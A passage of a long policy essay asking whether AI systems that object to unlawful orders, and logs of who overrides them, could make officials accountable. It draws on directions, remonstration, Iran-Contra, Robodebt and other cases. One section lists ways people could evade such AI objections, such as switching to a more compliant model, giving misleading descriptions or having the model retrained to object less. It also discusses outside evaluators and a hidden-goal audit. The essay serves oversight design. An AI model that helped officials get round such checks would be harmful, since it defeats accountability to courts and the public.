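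The newspaper puts the aid at £234 million, while Statewatch's *UK* describes a soft loan of £306 million, payable over 14 years from 1991. The lower figure may be the cost to the aid budget rather than the size of the loan.

Lankester's advice became public in October 1993, two years after building began, when the National Audit Office reported that he had opposed the project as inconsistent with the "prudent and economical" use of aid. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee then held an inquiry, and Hurd had to explain himself to it. In April 1994 an MP, Tony Worthington, asked what legal advice Hurd had taken before issuing the direction. The minister who replied did not mention any legal advice and said that Lankester had asked for a direction on grounds of economy and "not because of any issue of propriety" (Hansard's *HC Deb 22 April 1994 vol 241 c701W* (1994)).

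Despite that distinction, the High Court ruled that the aid was unlawful. The World Development Movement, a campaign group, had asked for judicial review, in which judges decide whether the government has acted within its legal powers. Lord Justice Rose and Mr Justice Scott Baker gave judgment on 10 November 1994 in *R v Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1994). Parliament had allowed the foreign secretary to spend this money on development, which the judges read to mean economically sound development, and the dam was not economically sound.

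Lankester had objected to the aid on economic grounds and had never claimed it was illegal. The court drew that conclusion itself. For an AI record, this suggests that the reasons in an objection may be more useful than its legal label. If a system cites the wrong statute but correctly reports that a file contains no evidence of fraud, a later court can still use that report.

The record also made it impossible for Hurd to blame his officials or to claim that nobody had warned him. But it did not stop him from signing, and the dam was built. The government did not appeal, and it kept paying for the project with money from outside the aid budget. Hurd remained foreign secretary until 1995. Lankester became permanent secretary of the Department for Education in 1994, so the objection does not seem to have ended his career either.

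Baroness Chalker, the minister for overseas development, told the House of Lords that the ODA was checking everything it funded for other schemes that might fall outside the court's reading of the law (Hansard, *HL Deb 28 November 1994 vol 559 cc26-7WA*). That check was a benefit, but it came from an audit report and a lawsuit as well as from the direction. Judicial review also tests whether a decision was lawful, not whether a person is guilty, so the case is little evidence of whether a similar file would be enough to convict anyone.

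### The German duty of remonstration

Only accounting officers can request British directions, which concern public money. In Germany, any civil servant who doubts that an instruction is lawful has a duty to object, which German lawyers call remonstration. Section 63 of the *Bundesbeamtengesetz* (2009) imposes this duty on federal officials, and section 36 of the *Beamtenstatusgesetz* (2008) imposes it on officials of the German states.

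German officials are personally responsible for the legality of what they do at work. An official who doubts that an instruction is legal must immediately tell her direct superior. If the superior maintains the instruction and she still has doubts, she must go to the next superior. If that person confirms it, she must carry it out but is not responsible for it. She can insist on written confirmation. When there is no time to reach the higher superior, the direct superior's confirmation is enough.

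Confirmation does not free the official from responsibility if the act violates human dignity, or if it is a criminal or regulatory offence and she could have recognised it as one. The judges in the High Command case similarly held officers responsible for passing on orders that were criminal on their face.

An anonymous template letter headed *Remonstration* shows how little paperwork an objection requires. It is for an officer told to carry out border checks. The officer fills in the place and date of the instruction, cites section 63 or section 36, and argues that the checks break European law on open borders. A higher superior then has to confirm the instruction or withdraw it.

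One part of the German rule would apply to AI quite naturally. A government could have its systems refuse outright where the law gives no official the power to confirm an instruction, and otherwise object and wait for a named superior to confirm it. The transfer of responsibility fits less well. A human official who remonstrates passes on responsibility that she would otherwise bear, but software has no legal responsibility to pass on. The staff who carry out the instruction after the override would need the protection instead. A caseworker who can see that her director overruled the system, and when, has evidence to show an inquiry.

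Remonstration is also weaker than a ministerial direction because the objection and the answer stay inside the hierarchy. Section 63 does not require anyone to send a copy to a parliament or an auditor. If neither superior wants to disclose the exchange, the official's own copy of the letter may be the only one that comes to light.

### A memo that nobody had to answer

In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay their childcare benefits. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. One early group of cases, which officials called CAF-11 Hawaï, concerned parents who had used the same childminding agency.

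On 8 March 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, rejected the authority's appeal against one of these parents. Two days later Sandra Palmen, who coordinated professional and legal standards in the benefits division, wrote a memo advising its managers to accept the parents' complaints and compensate them. The finance ministry later hired the accountancy firm PwC to find out what happened to the memo. The account below mostly follows PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021).

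Palmen sent the memo to a member of the management team on 13 March. Another member called it important but wanted one sentence changed. Palmen had written that nobody had involved her in the decision to appeal, and that she would have advised against it. The new wording was that the division could or should have made "a different choice". This removed the evidence that the division had gone to court without consulting its own specialist.

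The managers discussed the memo the next day, at an away day with no fixed procedure. They responded by setting up a working group to negotiate with the lawyer for some of the parents. The group insisted that parents first produce evidence, while the lawyer wanted one settlement for all the parents in the talks. By mid-June the lawyer had asked to suspend the talks. No manager ever had to sign a written rejection of the advice. When a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, debated the memo years later, its chair began by noting that the advice had not been followed.

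The memo then became very hard to find. It had no date, author, addressee or initials, and nobody sent it to the management team's secretary, so it never entered the document system. In the autumn of 2018 internal auditors searched a network drive for material on the case, but they searched file and folder names, not contents, and missed the memo.

The memo resurfaced inside the ministry on 4 June 2019, when the state secretary responsible, Menno Snel, wondered whether anyone had expressed doubts earlier. A colleague asked Palmen, and she sent the memo again. Officials referred to it in a draft factsheet but replaced that factsheet three days later with one on another subject, and PwC found no clear explanation for the change. On 5 June one official asked another not to circulate the memo or save it in the document system, and later said this was to avoid confusing a reconstruction of where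 it had been. The government confirmed in an answer to the Tweede Kamer that nobody took minutes of that week's meetings.

Several outsiders could have received the memo over the following year:

- In July 2019 the broadcaster RTL Nieuws requested all memos to the state secretary on this type of case. The ministry did not include Palmen's in its reply.
- Government auditors learned of it two days before they published their report in March 2020. They left it out because it added nothing to the question they were answering.
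- In August 2020 Palmen sent it to the official who was collecting documents for a parliamentary inquiry. He or she did not pass it on, because the inquiry had asked for documents that had reached the deputy director-general or someone higher.

In the last of these cases, managers never sent the warning memo upwards, so the inquiry did not get it. MPs noticed a reference to the memo in the archived draft factsheet and asked for it by name in October 2020. By the middle of that month, 24 staff had received it by email. The ministry released a redacted copy on 20 October and the full text on 4 December.

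PwC found no sign that Snel, the finance minister or the two most senior officials had been among them. Snel's successor told the Tweede Kamer that she and Snel were politically responsible and that Snel had never seen it. So Snel took responsibility for a decision he apparently did not know about, and the managers who knew about it had signed nothing.

The memo shows that the division's own specialist told its managers in March 2017 that they should pay, which the court ruling and an ombudsman's report of August 2017 could not show. Some of the people PwC interviewed thought the memo mattered less than its later fame suggests, because the ruling and the report already contained its main points. They are right as far as the parents' legal case goes. In its letter to parliament, the tax authority conceded that critical signals from staff had received attention "far too late" (Belastingdienst).

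### Pressure not to ask

Palmen wrote her objection down, but a more common problem in Britain may be that officials never formally object. The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers’ money* (2016) found that accounting officers seemed to lack the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because doing so is seen as bad for a civil servant's career. It named two expensive projects, a payment scheme for farmers and the health service's national IT programme, that never led to a direction despite clear concerns about value for money.

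*Ministerial Directions*, a page of examples on a civil-service reference site, describes how officials repeatedly expressed concern about the charity Kids Company while the government kept paying it. They insisted on a direction only in 2015, before one more payment, and the charity collapsed soon afterwards. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee later concluded that directions were "not being used effectively as an accountability control" (Civil Service World's *Publish accounting officers’ concerns on risky policies, say MPs*). According to the magazine Prospect, asking for a direction "may be career limiting" for the official, although ministers rarely suffer even when the direction turns out to be a mistake.

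This evidence is only suggestive. The auditors drew on about 300 of their own reports and on impressions from working with civil servants, and they accepted that private talks about a possible direction may have stopped bad decisions without leaving a record. Their report also predates the rise in directions that began in 2018. Officials may have become braver since then, but it seems at least as likely that the pandemic made it safe to ask for one, because minister and official often agreed that the money had to go out quickly and both wanted the paperwork to reflect that.

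One remedy is to make the objection routine, so that nobody needs courage to raise it. The Treasury now requires a written assessment against the four tests for every project in the government's major projects portfolio, and the department must publish a summary. Other spending still depends more on the individual. In April 2026 the Treasury told accounting officers that it would give fewer cases additional scrutiny and that they would be responsible for meeting the standards through their own departments' controls (HM Treasury, *Reforms to spending control and accountability framework*, 2026).

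### What an AI objection would need

An AI system's clearest advantage over a permanent secretary is that it has no promotion to lose. It can also object at any level of an organisation. In one count, permanent secretaries or their stand-ins requested 38 of the 41 British directions since April 2011 (Parallel Parliament), and someone in Palmen's position would have had no access to the procedure. But a minister can still press the people who set up the system to make it object less often. The record would therefore need to include changes to the system's settings and the name of whoever approved them.

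The other conditions depend on how a government builds the system.

| | Ministerial direction | Remonstration | Palmen memo | AI objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone have to answer? | Yes, the minister | Yes, a higher superior | No | Only if the system waits for an override |
| Is there a named decision-maker? | Yes, in writing | Yes, in writing if the official asks | No | Only if the login identifies a person with the authority to decide |
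| Does anyone outside get a copy? | Yes, MPs and auditors | Not automatically | No | Only if the system sends one |

The first two are easy to build. A system can be designed to wait for an answer, and the German rule suggests that the answer should come from someone above the person whose instruction caused the objection. Arkin's design went further and required two people. Without such a rule, the official who gave the instruction could dismiss the objection herself in a few seconds.

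Sending copies of AI objections outside government is harder because a committee of MPs can read 19 directions in a year, but not thousands of objections, many of them mistaken. A government could send only the overrides, and perhaps only those that involve more than a certain sum of money or affect someone's rights.

The Dutch case would have passed any reasonable filter of that kind. Suppose an AI system in the benefits division had raised Palmen's objection on 10 March 2017 and refused to process further repayments on the file until the director answered. The director would have had to stop the recoveries or sign for them. The national ombudsman was already investigating the same file and had sent the division a list of questions four months earlier. An automatic copy would have given the ombudsman the warning and the director's answer well before the ombudsman's August report.

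## The case that officials will keep the objection off the record

The director of the Dutch benefits division could have avoided an objecting system by asking a colleague to process the file by hand, and the ombudsman would then have received no record of an objection. People who doubt the value of override records expect officials to use this tactic, called displacement, whenever the matter is serious enough to interest a court later. They also expect the records that do exist to disappear before anyone asks for them.

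Officials have kept orders and objections from later investigators by never writing them down, tearing them up, recalling copies, leaving them in draft, and using channels that delete messages automatically. Each method has been well documented at least once. These cases came to light because the concealment partly failed, so they can't show how often officials try it or how often it works.

### An order nobody wrote down

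In October 1939 Adolf Hitler signed a note on his private letterhead that gave Philipp Bouhler, a senior party official, and Karl Brandt, Hitler's doctor, the power to let physicians kill patients they judged incurable. He backdated it to 1 September, the day he invaded Poland. By August 1941 the programme's staff had murdered about 70,000 people in gas chambers. American prosecutors put the note in evidence when they tried Brandt after the war.

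Nobody has found an equivalent document for the murder of six million Jews. Historians generally think that Hitler gave his approval orally, to the SS leader Heinrich Himmler and a few others. They disagree about when, and about whether there was one decision or several.

Historians have established Hitler's responsibility for the murder of the Jews mainly from papers that other people wrote. In July 1942 Himmler wrote to a subordinate that Hitler had laid a very difficult order on his shoulders, to clear the occupied east of Jews. In December he sent Hitler a report counting 363,211 Jews among the people his men had killed there in four months, and an adjutant marked it as submitted. Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, testified at Nuremberg that Himmler had told him of Hitler's order in the summer of 1941, although many historians think Höss got the date wrong.

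The Nuremberg judges did not need an extermination order signed by Hitler, because he was dead and the defendants had signed many documents themselves. But the British writer David Irving used the lack of a signed order to argue, for more than twenty years, that Hitler had not ordered the extermination of the Jews. In 2000 he lost a libel case in London against the historian Deborah Lipstadt, after her defence presented the surviving documents to the judge.

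So a missing order does not make proof impossible. The proof in this case came from letters, timetables and reports that the staff of an enormous operation wrote over years. An official who speaks to one aide, or gives instructions to software instead of subordinates, would leave far less evidence. The 1939 note also suggests why some orders are written down, since the people carrying out the killings wanted legal cover. Software doesn't need legal cover, so it will require a signature only if its designers program it to require one.

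### The finding in the burn basket

The US Congress had tried to solve this problem in 1974 by barring the CIA from spending money on covert operations abroad unless the President found that the operation was important to national security, a decision officials call a finding. One purpose of the law was to stop presidents from claiming that they had known nothing.

In November 1985 the CIA helped Israel ship American HAWK anti-aircraft missiles to Iran, as part of an effort to free American hostages in Lebanon. The CIA had no presidential finding authorizing its role, so its lawyers drafted one that approved the shipment retroactively. President Reagan signed it on 5 December at a briefing by his new national security adviser, Vice Admiral John Poindexter. Nobody made a copy, according to the congressional investigators' report, *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987). John McMahon, the CIA's deputy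 director, knew of no other finding that had not been copied. The original went into the safe of Poindexter's military assistant, Commander Paul Thompson.

Two days later Reagan met his advisers to discuss further arms sales. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, objected that the sales would break the embargo on Iran and the Arms Export Control Act. George Shultz, the secretary of state, recalled Reagan answering that Americans would never forgive him if he failed to free the hostages "over this legal question". Shultz took this as banter from a frustrated man. According to McMahon and Weinberger, nobody mentioned the finding.

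The people in the room disagreed afterwards about what Reagan had decided. Poindexter thought Reagan wanted to pursue every means of freeing the hostages. Robert McFarlane, whom Poindexter had just replaced, thought Reagan had ruled out more sales for the time being, and Weinberger told an aide that the plan was finished. An override screen would have prevented this confusion, because it would have required a yes or a no. On 17 January 1986, Reagan signed a finding that authorised the sales.

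By November 1986 the sales were public and cabinet members were giving conflicting accounts of the missile shipment. On the 21st the attorney general, Edwin Meese, called Poindexter to say he was sending people to look at the files. Thompson brought in the envelope of findings and, as Poindexter remembered it, said, "They'll have a field day with this." Poindexter read the December finding, tore it up and put it in the burn basket behind his desk. He told Congress, in testimony that Brown University reproduces, that he had wanted to protect Reagan from political embarrassment and that Reagan had not authorised him to destroy the finding.

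Destroying the finding concealed it for a while. Thompson told congressional investigators in April 1987 that he had never seen it. After Poindexter described the scene to them, Thompson remembered him ripping up a document because it was no longer necessary. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel who investigated the affair, compared these statements in *Paul B. Thompson*, a chapter of his final report. He considered the evidence for a false-statements case strong but decided not to prosecute. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the White House was still asserting in November 1987 that Reagan had never signed the finding.

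Poindexter's notes of the December briefing mentioned the finding, and the CIA still had a draft. Investigators also recovered old messages from the White House computer system. Poindexter said his policy had been to erase such messages and that Colonel Oliver North of his staff had apparently not done it "the right way".

But the fullest account came from Poindexter, who testified only under an immunity order that barred prosecutors from using his words against him. Juries later convicted him on five counts and North on three. An appeals panel threw out North's convictions because immunised testimony had tainted his trial, and it threw out Poindexter's too, according to the National Archives' *Independent Counsel Walsh*. If the CIA's files had held a copy of the finding, Congress would have had less reason to grant immunity.

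The episode also shows the value of a dated objection. After the sales became public, the Justice Department said the 1985 shipments had been legal. The Office of the Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary* points out that this did not match the advice Reagan had received at the time. In 1991 Congress required written findings, banned retroactive ones and told the President to report them in writing to its intelligence committees. The last requirement matters most here, because Poindexter could not have torn up a paper he had already sent to Congress.

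### A memorandum called back

In December 2005 Congress passed the McCain Amendment, which prohibited cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment anywhere in the world. The Justice Department held that the CIA could keep using its harsh interrogation methods. Philip Zelikow, then counselor to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, disagreed in a memorandum dated 15 February 2006, of which there was more than one copy. He argued that courts were least likely to accept waterboarding, slamming prisoners into walls, dousing, stress positions and cramped confinement.

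In 2009 he wrote that the White House had tried to collect and destroy every copy. He had not seen an order to do so but had heard about it from a colleague, he said in an interview reported in KPBS's *Was Critical Note Muzzled by Bush White House* (2009). He guessed that a copy or two survived at the State Department, which released one marked "draft" on 3 April 2012 after a freedom-of-information request from the National Security Archive (2012), a group that collects declassified documents.

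The memorandum is milder than its reputation. Zelikow thought that courts would probably accept slapping, and might accept nudity, sleep deprivation and liquid diets. His post did not entitle him to give legal opinions, and he said that colleagues at other agencies were free to ignore him. He also said that trying to destroy the copies was not obstruction of justice. *Approving Torture and Destroying Documents* (2012), a post on the Archive's blog Unredacted, disagreed, citing the federal law that requires agency heads to report unlawful destruction of records.

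The memorandum would have given a prosecutor evidence of notice, much as the Canaris memorandum did. But it appeared six years late, when the Justice Department had already shown little interest in prosecuting such cases. Recalling paper copies from several agencies takes time, and someone may keep one, but if all the copies of an AI objection are on one department's servers, an administrator could delete them in an afternoon.

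### Advice that stayed in draft

Australian officials obtained unwelcome legal advice without formally receiving it. From 2015 to 2019, their government ran Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare payments. It spread a person's annual income evenly across the year and raised a debt where the result did not match the fortnightly earnings the person had reported. A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, concluded in July 2023 that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the rules for calculating income in the Social Security Act.

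Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned about the plan before it started. Cameron Brown, a former director there, told the commission that the advice was "as definitive as I've ever seen" and that the proposal needed substantial changes. But SBS reported that Lisa Keeling, a departmental lawyer, had found no evidence that anyone passed the advice to the Department of Human Services, which had proposed the scheme, before it began.

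Later the Department of Social Services obtained advice from the law firm Clayton Utz. Nobody finalised it or gave it to the department's secretary, who said she first learned of it in November 2019. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* quotes the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, calling the habit of leaving advice in draft an "alarming feature" of the evidence. InQld's *If legal advice isn't what the government wants to hear* (2022) recounts a hearing at which a departmental lawyer named Pulford explained that outside advice always arrived as a draft, and the section that had asked for it then decided whether to finalise it. When Holmes asked whether the department simply left unfavourable advice in draft, so that it never represented anything, Pulford answered, "Yes Commissioner."

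The practice protected the people at the top. Mulgan (2024) writes in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* that the missing advice "licensed ministers to maintain that the Scheme was legally sound". Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, used this defence. Australia's anti-corruption commission cleared him of corruption and put his failure to see that the advice was misleading down to the departments. He responded that he had relied on it in good faith, according to AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair*. The commission heard 39 witnesses in private, which Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises, so the public can't easily judge whether he should have known.

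Leaving the advice unfinished kept it from the people who could have stopped the scheme and gave them an excuse, but the drafts survived, and a commission with the power to demand documents found them. The Royal Commission recommended that new policy proposals include the underlying legal advice, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) notes. Cabinet ministers would then find it hard to say they had never received the advice.

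An AI system could do better here, because its objection is complete as soon as it appears on the screen, without a section head having to finalise it. That advantage disappears if the system has a trial mode that shows officials how it would respond without creating an entry, because the trial answer then serves the same purpose as the Australian draft.

### Messages set to disappear

In March 2025 senior American officials used Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss an imminent attack on the Houthis in Yemen. Several people in the group had set the app to delete messages automatically. The public learned of the conversation because somebody had added the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg to it by mistake. American Oversight, a campaign group, sued the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and other officials under the Federal Records Act, which requires agencies to preserve records of their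 work.

On 20 June 2025, Judge James Boasberg declined to order the recovery of messages that Signal had already erased, because American Oversight had given him no reason to think that the attorney general could get them back. That reason did not apply to messages still awaiting deletion, since she could tell officials to stop the deletion. Michigan Public's *Federal judge declines to order Trump officials to recover deleted Signal messages* adds that he thought the claim against the agencies' formal record-keeping programmes would probably fail. An agency's leaders can still hold discussions elsewhere even if its record-keeping rules are sound.

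The order required only that the agency heads tell the acting archivist about any Signal chats they knew of that contained records at risk, and that the acting archivist then ask the attorney general to act and notify Congress. The acting archivist at the time was Marco Rubio, who was also secretary of state and a defendant in the case, so the judge was relying on him to start the effort to save his colleagues' messages. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Oversight v. Hegseth*, the two sides asked for a pause in September because they thought they might settle, and they filed a joint report in December. The docket still lists the case as open.

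The government denied breaking the law. American Oversight (2025) has brought a second suit over the use of Signal and Google Docs at the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team in the Trump administration. Whatever the courts decide, the timing of the June ruling matters for AI records, because by then a judge could protect only the records that still existed. The best copy of the Yemen chat belonged to an outsider who was not supposed to have it.

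### Ways around an objecting system

An official who faces an objection can most simply ask a person instead, without having to destroy any records. The colonel could telephone a captain and have him enter the target by hand. This is not entirely bad for the public, because the captain might refuse and could testify later, as Lahousen did about Keitel. But he might also obey, and then any dispute about the warning would come down to the colonel's word against his.

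Officials can also look for a more compliant model. GenAI.mil already offers several models, so an official who gets an objection from one can put the same request to another. If each model has a separate log, an investigator who obtains only the second model's log will see the request but no objection.

The official can also describe the order so that nothing looks wrong. Unless the system can check other sources, it has little to object to. The file would then contain an exchange with no objection, which helps the official.

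Someone senior enough might have the supplier retrain the model, or have an administrator adjust its settings, so that it objects to less. The American government has a lot of influence over these suppliers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* lists Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each with four companies, control over export licences for chips, antitrust enforcement, and the security approvals that decide what agencies may buy. It notes that officials need not ask for anything, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants. If the changed model no longer objected, there would be no objection to record and no override for an official to sign.

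Officials' last option is to let the system object, then sign the override and classify the file. The law professor Ashley Deeks writes in *Losing public law values*, a Miller Center excerpt from her book *The Double Black Box* (2025), that secrecy can prevent outsiders from telling whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried out a particular drone strike. She adds that such matters seldom reach court, and that judges usually defer to the executive when they do. Classification can also stop a prosecution. One of Walsh's Iran-Contra cases, against a CIA official, ended on national security grounds before a jury could decide it.

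### Copies outside and chained entries

Supporters of override records have a good answer to the Poindexter case, which is to keep any such official from holding the only copy. They would use a log that shows tampering, send copies automatically to someone outside, and penalize gaps.

The log depends on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. For a good function, nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that produces the same code. In a hash chain, the system calculates each entry's code from that entry's text and the previous entry's code. The three entries below, from the colonel's night, use invented four-character codes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64-character codes.

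| Entry | Text | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10, instruction: add the building at the north end of the bridge | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:10, objection: protected site, no warning found | 7c1e | b402 |
| 3 | 02:14, override by the colonel: clinic empty since Tuesday, proceed | b402 | 19fd |

Suppose somebody at headquarters later changes entry 2 to "no objection", and its code becomes e83a. Entry 3 still contains b402, so anyone who checks the chain can see that the two entries no longer match. A careful forger would therefore also recalculate entry 3, which might change its code to 5d70, and the chain would look consistent again.

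The forger can't change a code that the system has already sent outside headquarters. If the system sent the code 19fd to an auditor at 02:14 and the chain now ends differently, the auditor can tell that somebody has altered an entry. If nobody outside holds a code, a headquarters that controls the whole log can rebuild it from the first entry, so the mathematics adds little protection.

The auditor would know only that the log had changed, because the code 19fd does not contain the words of the objection. If headquarters wiped all three entries, the auditor would have proof of a deletion but no evidence of what the colonel had read. That is still more than Congress had at first about the December finding. The auditor could recover the words only if somebody outside had a full copy.

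The codes also suit secret work because they reveal almost nothing about the text. A defence ministry could send them to a court every minute without disclosing a single target, as long as it mixed some random characters into each entry. Otherwise an outsider could guess a short text and check the guess against the code. The ministry could also send the full entries encrypted and leave the key with a judge.

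Penalties are the weakest part of the reply. Wilfully destroying federal records is already a crime in the United States, yet nobody prosecuted José Rodriguez, who ran the CIA's clandestine service, for destroying 92 videotapes of interrogations. According to an email that Unredacted quotes, he thought the anger over the destruction would be nothing compared with the reaction if the public saw the tapes. By that reasoning, a penalty for destroying a record deters officials only if it is worse than the consequences of keeping the record, and few penalties are that severe when the record is evidence of a war crime.

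In American federal civil cases, if one side deliberately loses electronic evidence to keep it from the other, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the side that lost it. A criminal court can't convict an official on such a presumption, because the prosecution has to prove guilt. At most, a missing entry might help to show that the official had something to hide.

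Penalising the act might work better than penalising the person. A government could treat any payment or strike without a matching entry in the record as unauthorised. The caseworker or pilot who carried it out would then lose the protection that a German official gets from written confirmation. Subordinates would have a selfish reason to insist on the record, and they would be present when somebody proposed to do without it.

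### An override count without the reasons

Designers can choose, for respectable reasons, to keep records inside the organization rather than in outside custody. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, posted on the Alignment Forum in 2026, is an example. Someone who had left Google DeepMind wrote it for a company that sells AI to military, intelligence and police agencies. It sets limits on weapons that choose targets without appropriate human control and on profiling people who are not already under investigation. A review body of seven senior employees would check contracts against these limits.

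The review body cannot block a contract. If it finds that a contract breaks the rules, only the chief scientist or the chief executive can decide to go ahead, and whoever does so must explain the decision in writing within 30 days. If a majority of the body still disagrees, it can say so in writing. Once a year, all employees who work on the relevant AI learn how many times the leadership overrode a finding and at what level. This arrangement is close to an override record, although it would cover company leaders' decisions about what to sell rather than officials' decisions about military strikes.

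The findings, explanations and replies stay secret. A company lawyer attends every discussion so that the company can claim attorney-client privilege, the rule that lets a client withhold confidential legal advice from a court. According to the proposal, a plaintiff could not compel disclosure of the record, but the company could release it to help show that it had been careful. American courts might not accept all of this, because a lawyer's presence does not automatically make a conversation privileged, and judges dislike it when a party releases only the helpful parts of a secret file.

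The author acknowledges that the privilege was a concession to the sales and legal departments, as were two seats for the sales side and a cap on delays. There is also a reasonable argument for it, which is that reviewers may write less if they expect a plaintiff to read their findings. But a government that copied the design could announce that it had recorded 40 overrides last year while the privilege kept prosecutors from reading any of them.

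Parts of the same proposal would make a record harder to hide. The company could dissolve the review body only after 30 days' notice, and it would have to disclose any unresolved findings to employees first. An employee could ask whether her project was going ahead under an override, and could then decline to work on it. Many people would therefore know that an override existed, and an investigator could learn from them which records to look for.

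The proposal also treats the AI's refusals as less important than the monitoring around them. The company may adjust what the model refuses through its normal procedures, but nobody may remove the monitoring without the review body's approval. The proposal also keeps targeting and surveillance off air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks, because the company could not monitor them. But a government's most secret work is likely to run on such systems. Somebody would then have to carry the automatic copies out on a disk, and could lose it.

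### Evaluators outside the executive

Even someone with custody of the log would have to test the model to find out whether anybody had made it more obliging. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that every American institution now in a position to test frontier models belongs to the executive branch. Those institutions have good reason to check whether a model favours its developer or a foreign power, but much less reason to check whether it favours the administration they serve.

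It proposes that Congress give the job to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, or to a new body with similar independence. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models agencies use and would report to Congress. The evaluator would need deep access to those models. In one experiment, researchers hid a goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Auditors with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed.

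Detecting a drop in objections should be easier than finding a hidden goal. An evaluator could keep a secret set of unlawful instructions, test each new version of the model on them, and compare how often each version fails to object. If the March version missed three times as many as the February version, someone would have to explain why. The Foundation also concedes that the access an evaluator needs to check a model can be used to shape it. Moving the evaluator to Congress changes who might be tempted to use the access that way.

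In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose placing more of the controls outside the organisation that runs the AI system. An independent registry would link every system to one or more identified people or organisations that answer for it, and software would check each act against the law in force at that moment. They consider rules written only by the organisation that runs the system insufficient, because such rules control what the system can reach but don't settle whose authority it acts under. They list participants outside the framework as one of its limits and testing in practice as an open question.

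### Which routes custody closes

Outside custody works best against the older methods, which require someone to get rid of an existing document, and is much less effective when the official avoids creating one.

| Route | Effect of an outside copy | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying, altering or recalling the record | Closes it, if the full text leaves at once | Pressure on whoever holds the copy |
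| Leaving the objection in draft | Closes it, if every objection goes out | Trial modes that keep no log |
| Trying another model | Closes it among systems that share a log | Private accounts |
| Having the model changed | Preserves the version and the date | Someone must test for a higher miss rate |
| Classifying the file | Prevents quiet destruction | A judge or cleared auditor must be willing to open it |
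| Describing the order misleadingly | Preserves the exact words | Proof of what the official knew and left out |
| Asking a person, or using a channel that deletes itself | None | Witnesses, and traces of the act |

The last row is the most serious, because it includes the easiest thing for an official to do. The traces an act leaves offer some help, since a bomb comes out of an inventory, an aircraft has a flight log, and a benefit payment passes through a bank. If the law required every target to go through the objecting system, an auditor could compare the strikes with the system's entries and ask about any strike without one. The judges in Galić's case reasoned similarly when they treated his corps's use of ammunition as evidence of what he knew.

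An auditor who could see the flight logs would catch the colonel who telephoned the captain by making that comparison. But the comparison would miss an official who quietly decides to do nothing, for example by not investigating a death in custody, because there is no act to match against the log.

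## The case that the record helps the defence or exposes the wrong person

Even if an outside auditor holds a full copy of the log and every instruction goes through the objecting system, the log could still help an official who gave an unlawful order, or lead to a subordinate being blamed.

### When the system does not object

If a system misses one unlawful instruction in ten, the official who gave that instruction has evidence she would not have had without the system, a dated record of a legal check that found nothing wrong.

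American interrogators had a stronger version of this defence in memoranda that the Justice Department wrote for the CIA between 2002 and 2005. On 1 August 2002 Jay Bybee, head of the department's Office of Legal Counsel, signed an opinion that the CIA could use ten techniques, including waterboarding, on the prisoner Abu Zubaydah without breaking the federal law against torture. A more general memorandum issued that day defined torture very narrowly. Jack Goldsmith withdrew the general memorandum for the department in 2004, after it had leaked, but in May 2005 Steven Bradbury, then running the office, signed three more opinions that the techniques were lawful. Goldsmith later wrote that the office could hand out "get-out-of-jail-free cards".

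The memoranda protected people who relied on them. In December 2005, in the same act as the McCain Amendment, Congress made good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice an important factor in deciding whether an interrogator should have known a practice was unlawful. When President Obama released four of the memoranda in April 2009, he said the government would not prosecute people who had relied on them in good faith. His attorney general, Eric Holder, had a prosecutor look into the treatment of about a hundred prisoners, but ruled out charges against anyone who had stayed within the legal advice. The inquiry ended in 2012 without charges.

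An AI system's silence should protect an official much less than these memoranda did. The Office of Legal Counsel belongs to the department that would have to bring the prosecution, and government agencies treat its opinions as binding. Its lawyers also gave reasons, which are absent when an AI system simply doesn't object. They listed the facts they had relied on, and Bybee warned that if those facts changed, his advice "would not necessarily apply".

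Ordinary people may still give some weight to an AI's failure to object. Researchers at Georgetown University and ETH Zurich asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, they concluded that doctors who follow such advice are probably safer from a lawsuit than many people think, even if the treatment is nonstandard. The AI in that experiment had recommended a treatment, so an official who can only say that hers did not object has a weaker argument, though a jury might not notice the difference.

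Designers can reduce the problem by having the system record what it checked. An entry that reads "Coordinates compared with the protected-sites list; occupants not checked" is much harder to pass off as legal clearance than one that reads "No objection". Bybee's list of facts was useful in this way in 2004, when the CIA's inspector general compared what the lawyers had approved with what interrogators had done. He found that the interrogators had used far more water than the approved description of waterboarding implied.

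A prosecutor could also rerun the same version of the model with a fact that the official had left out. If the model then objects nearly every time, the official may appear to have avoided an objection by concealing the fact, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that she knew it.

Senior officials may not need to rely on the AI's silence, because they can ask government lawyers for an opinion. *The Troubling Defense of the Second Strike* (Anderson and Orpett, 2025) reports that the Office of Legal Counsel has written a classified opinion that the government uses to justify its strikes on suspected drug boats. An official with such an opinion could cite it on the override screen, and her lawyer could later argue that she had reasonably followed legal advice over the AI's objection.

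### What an objection is worth at different error rates

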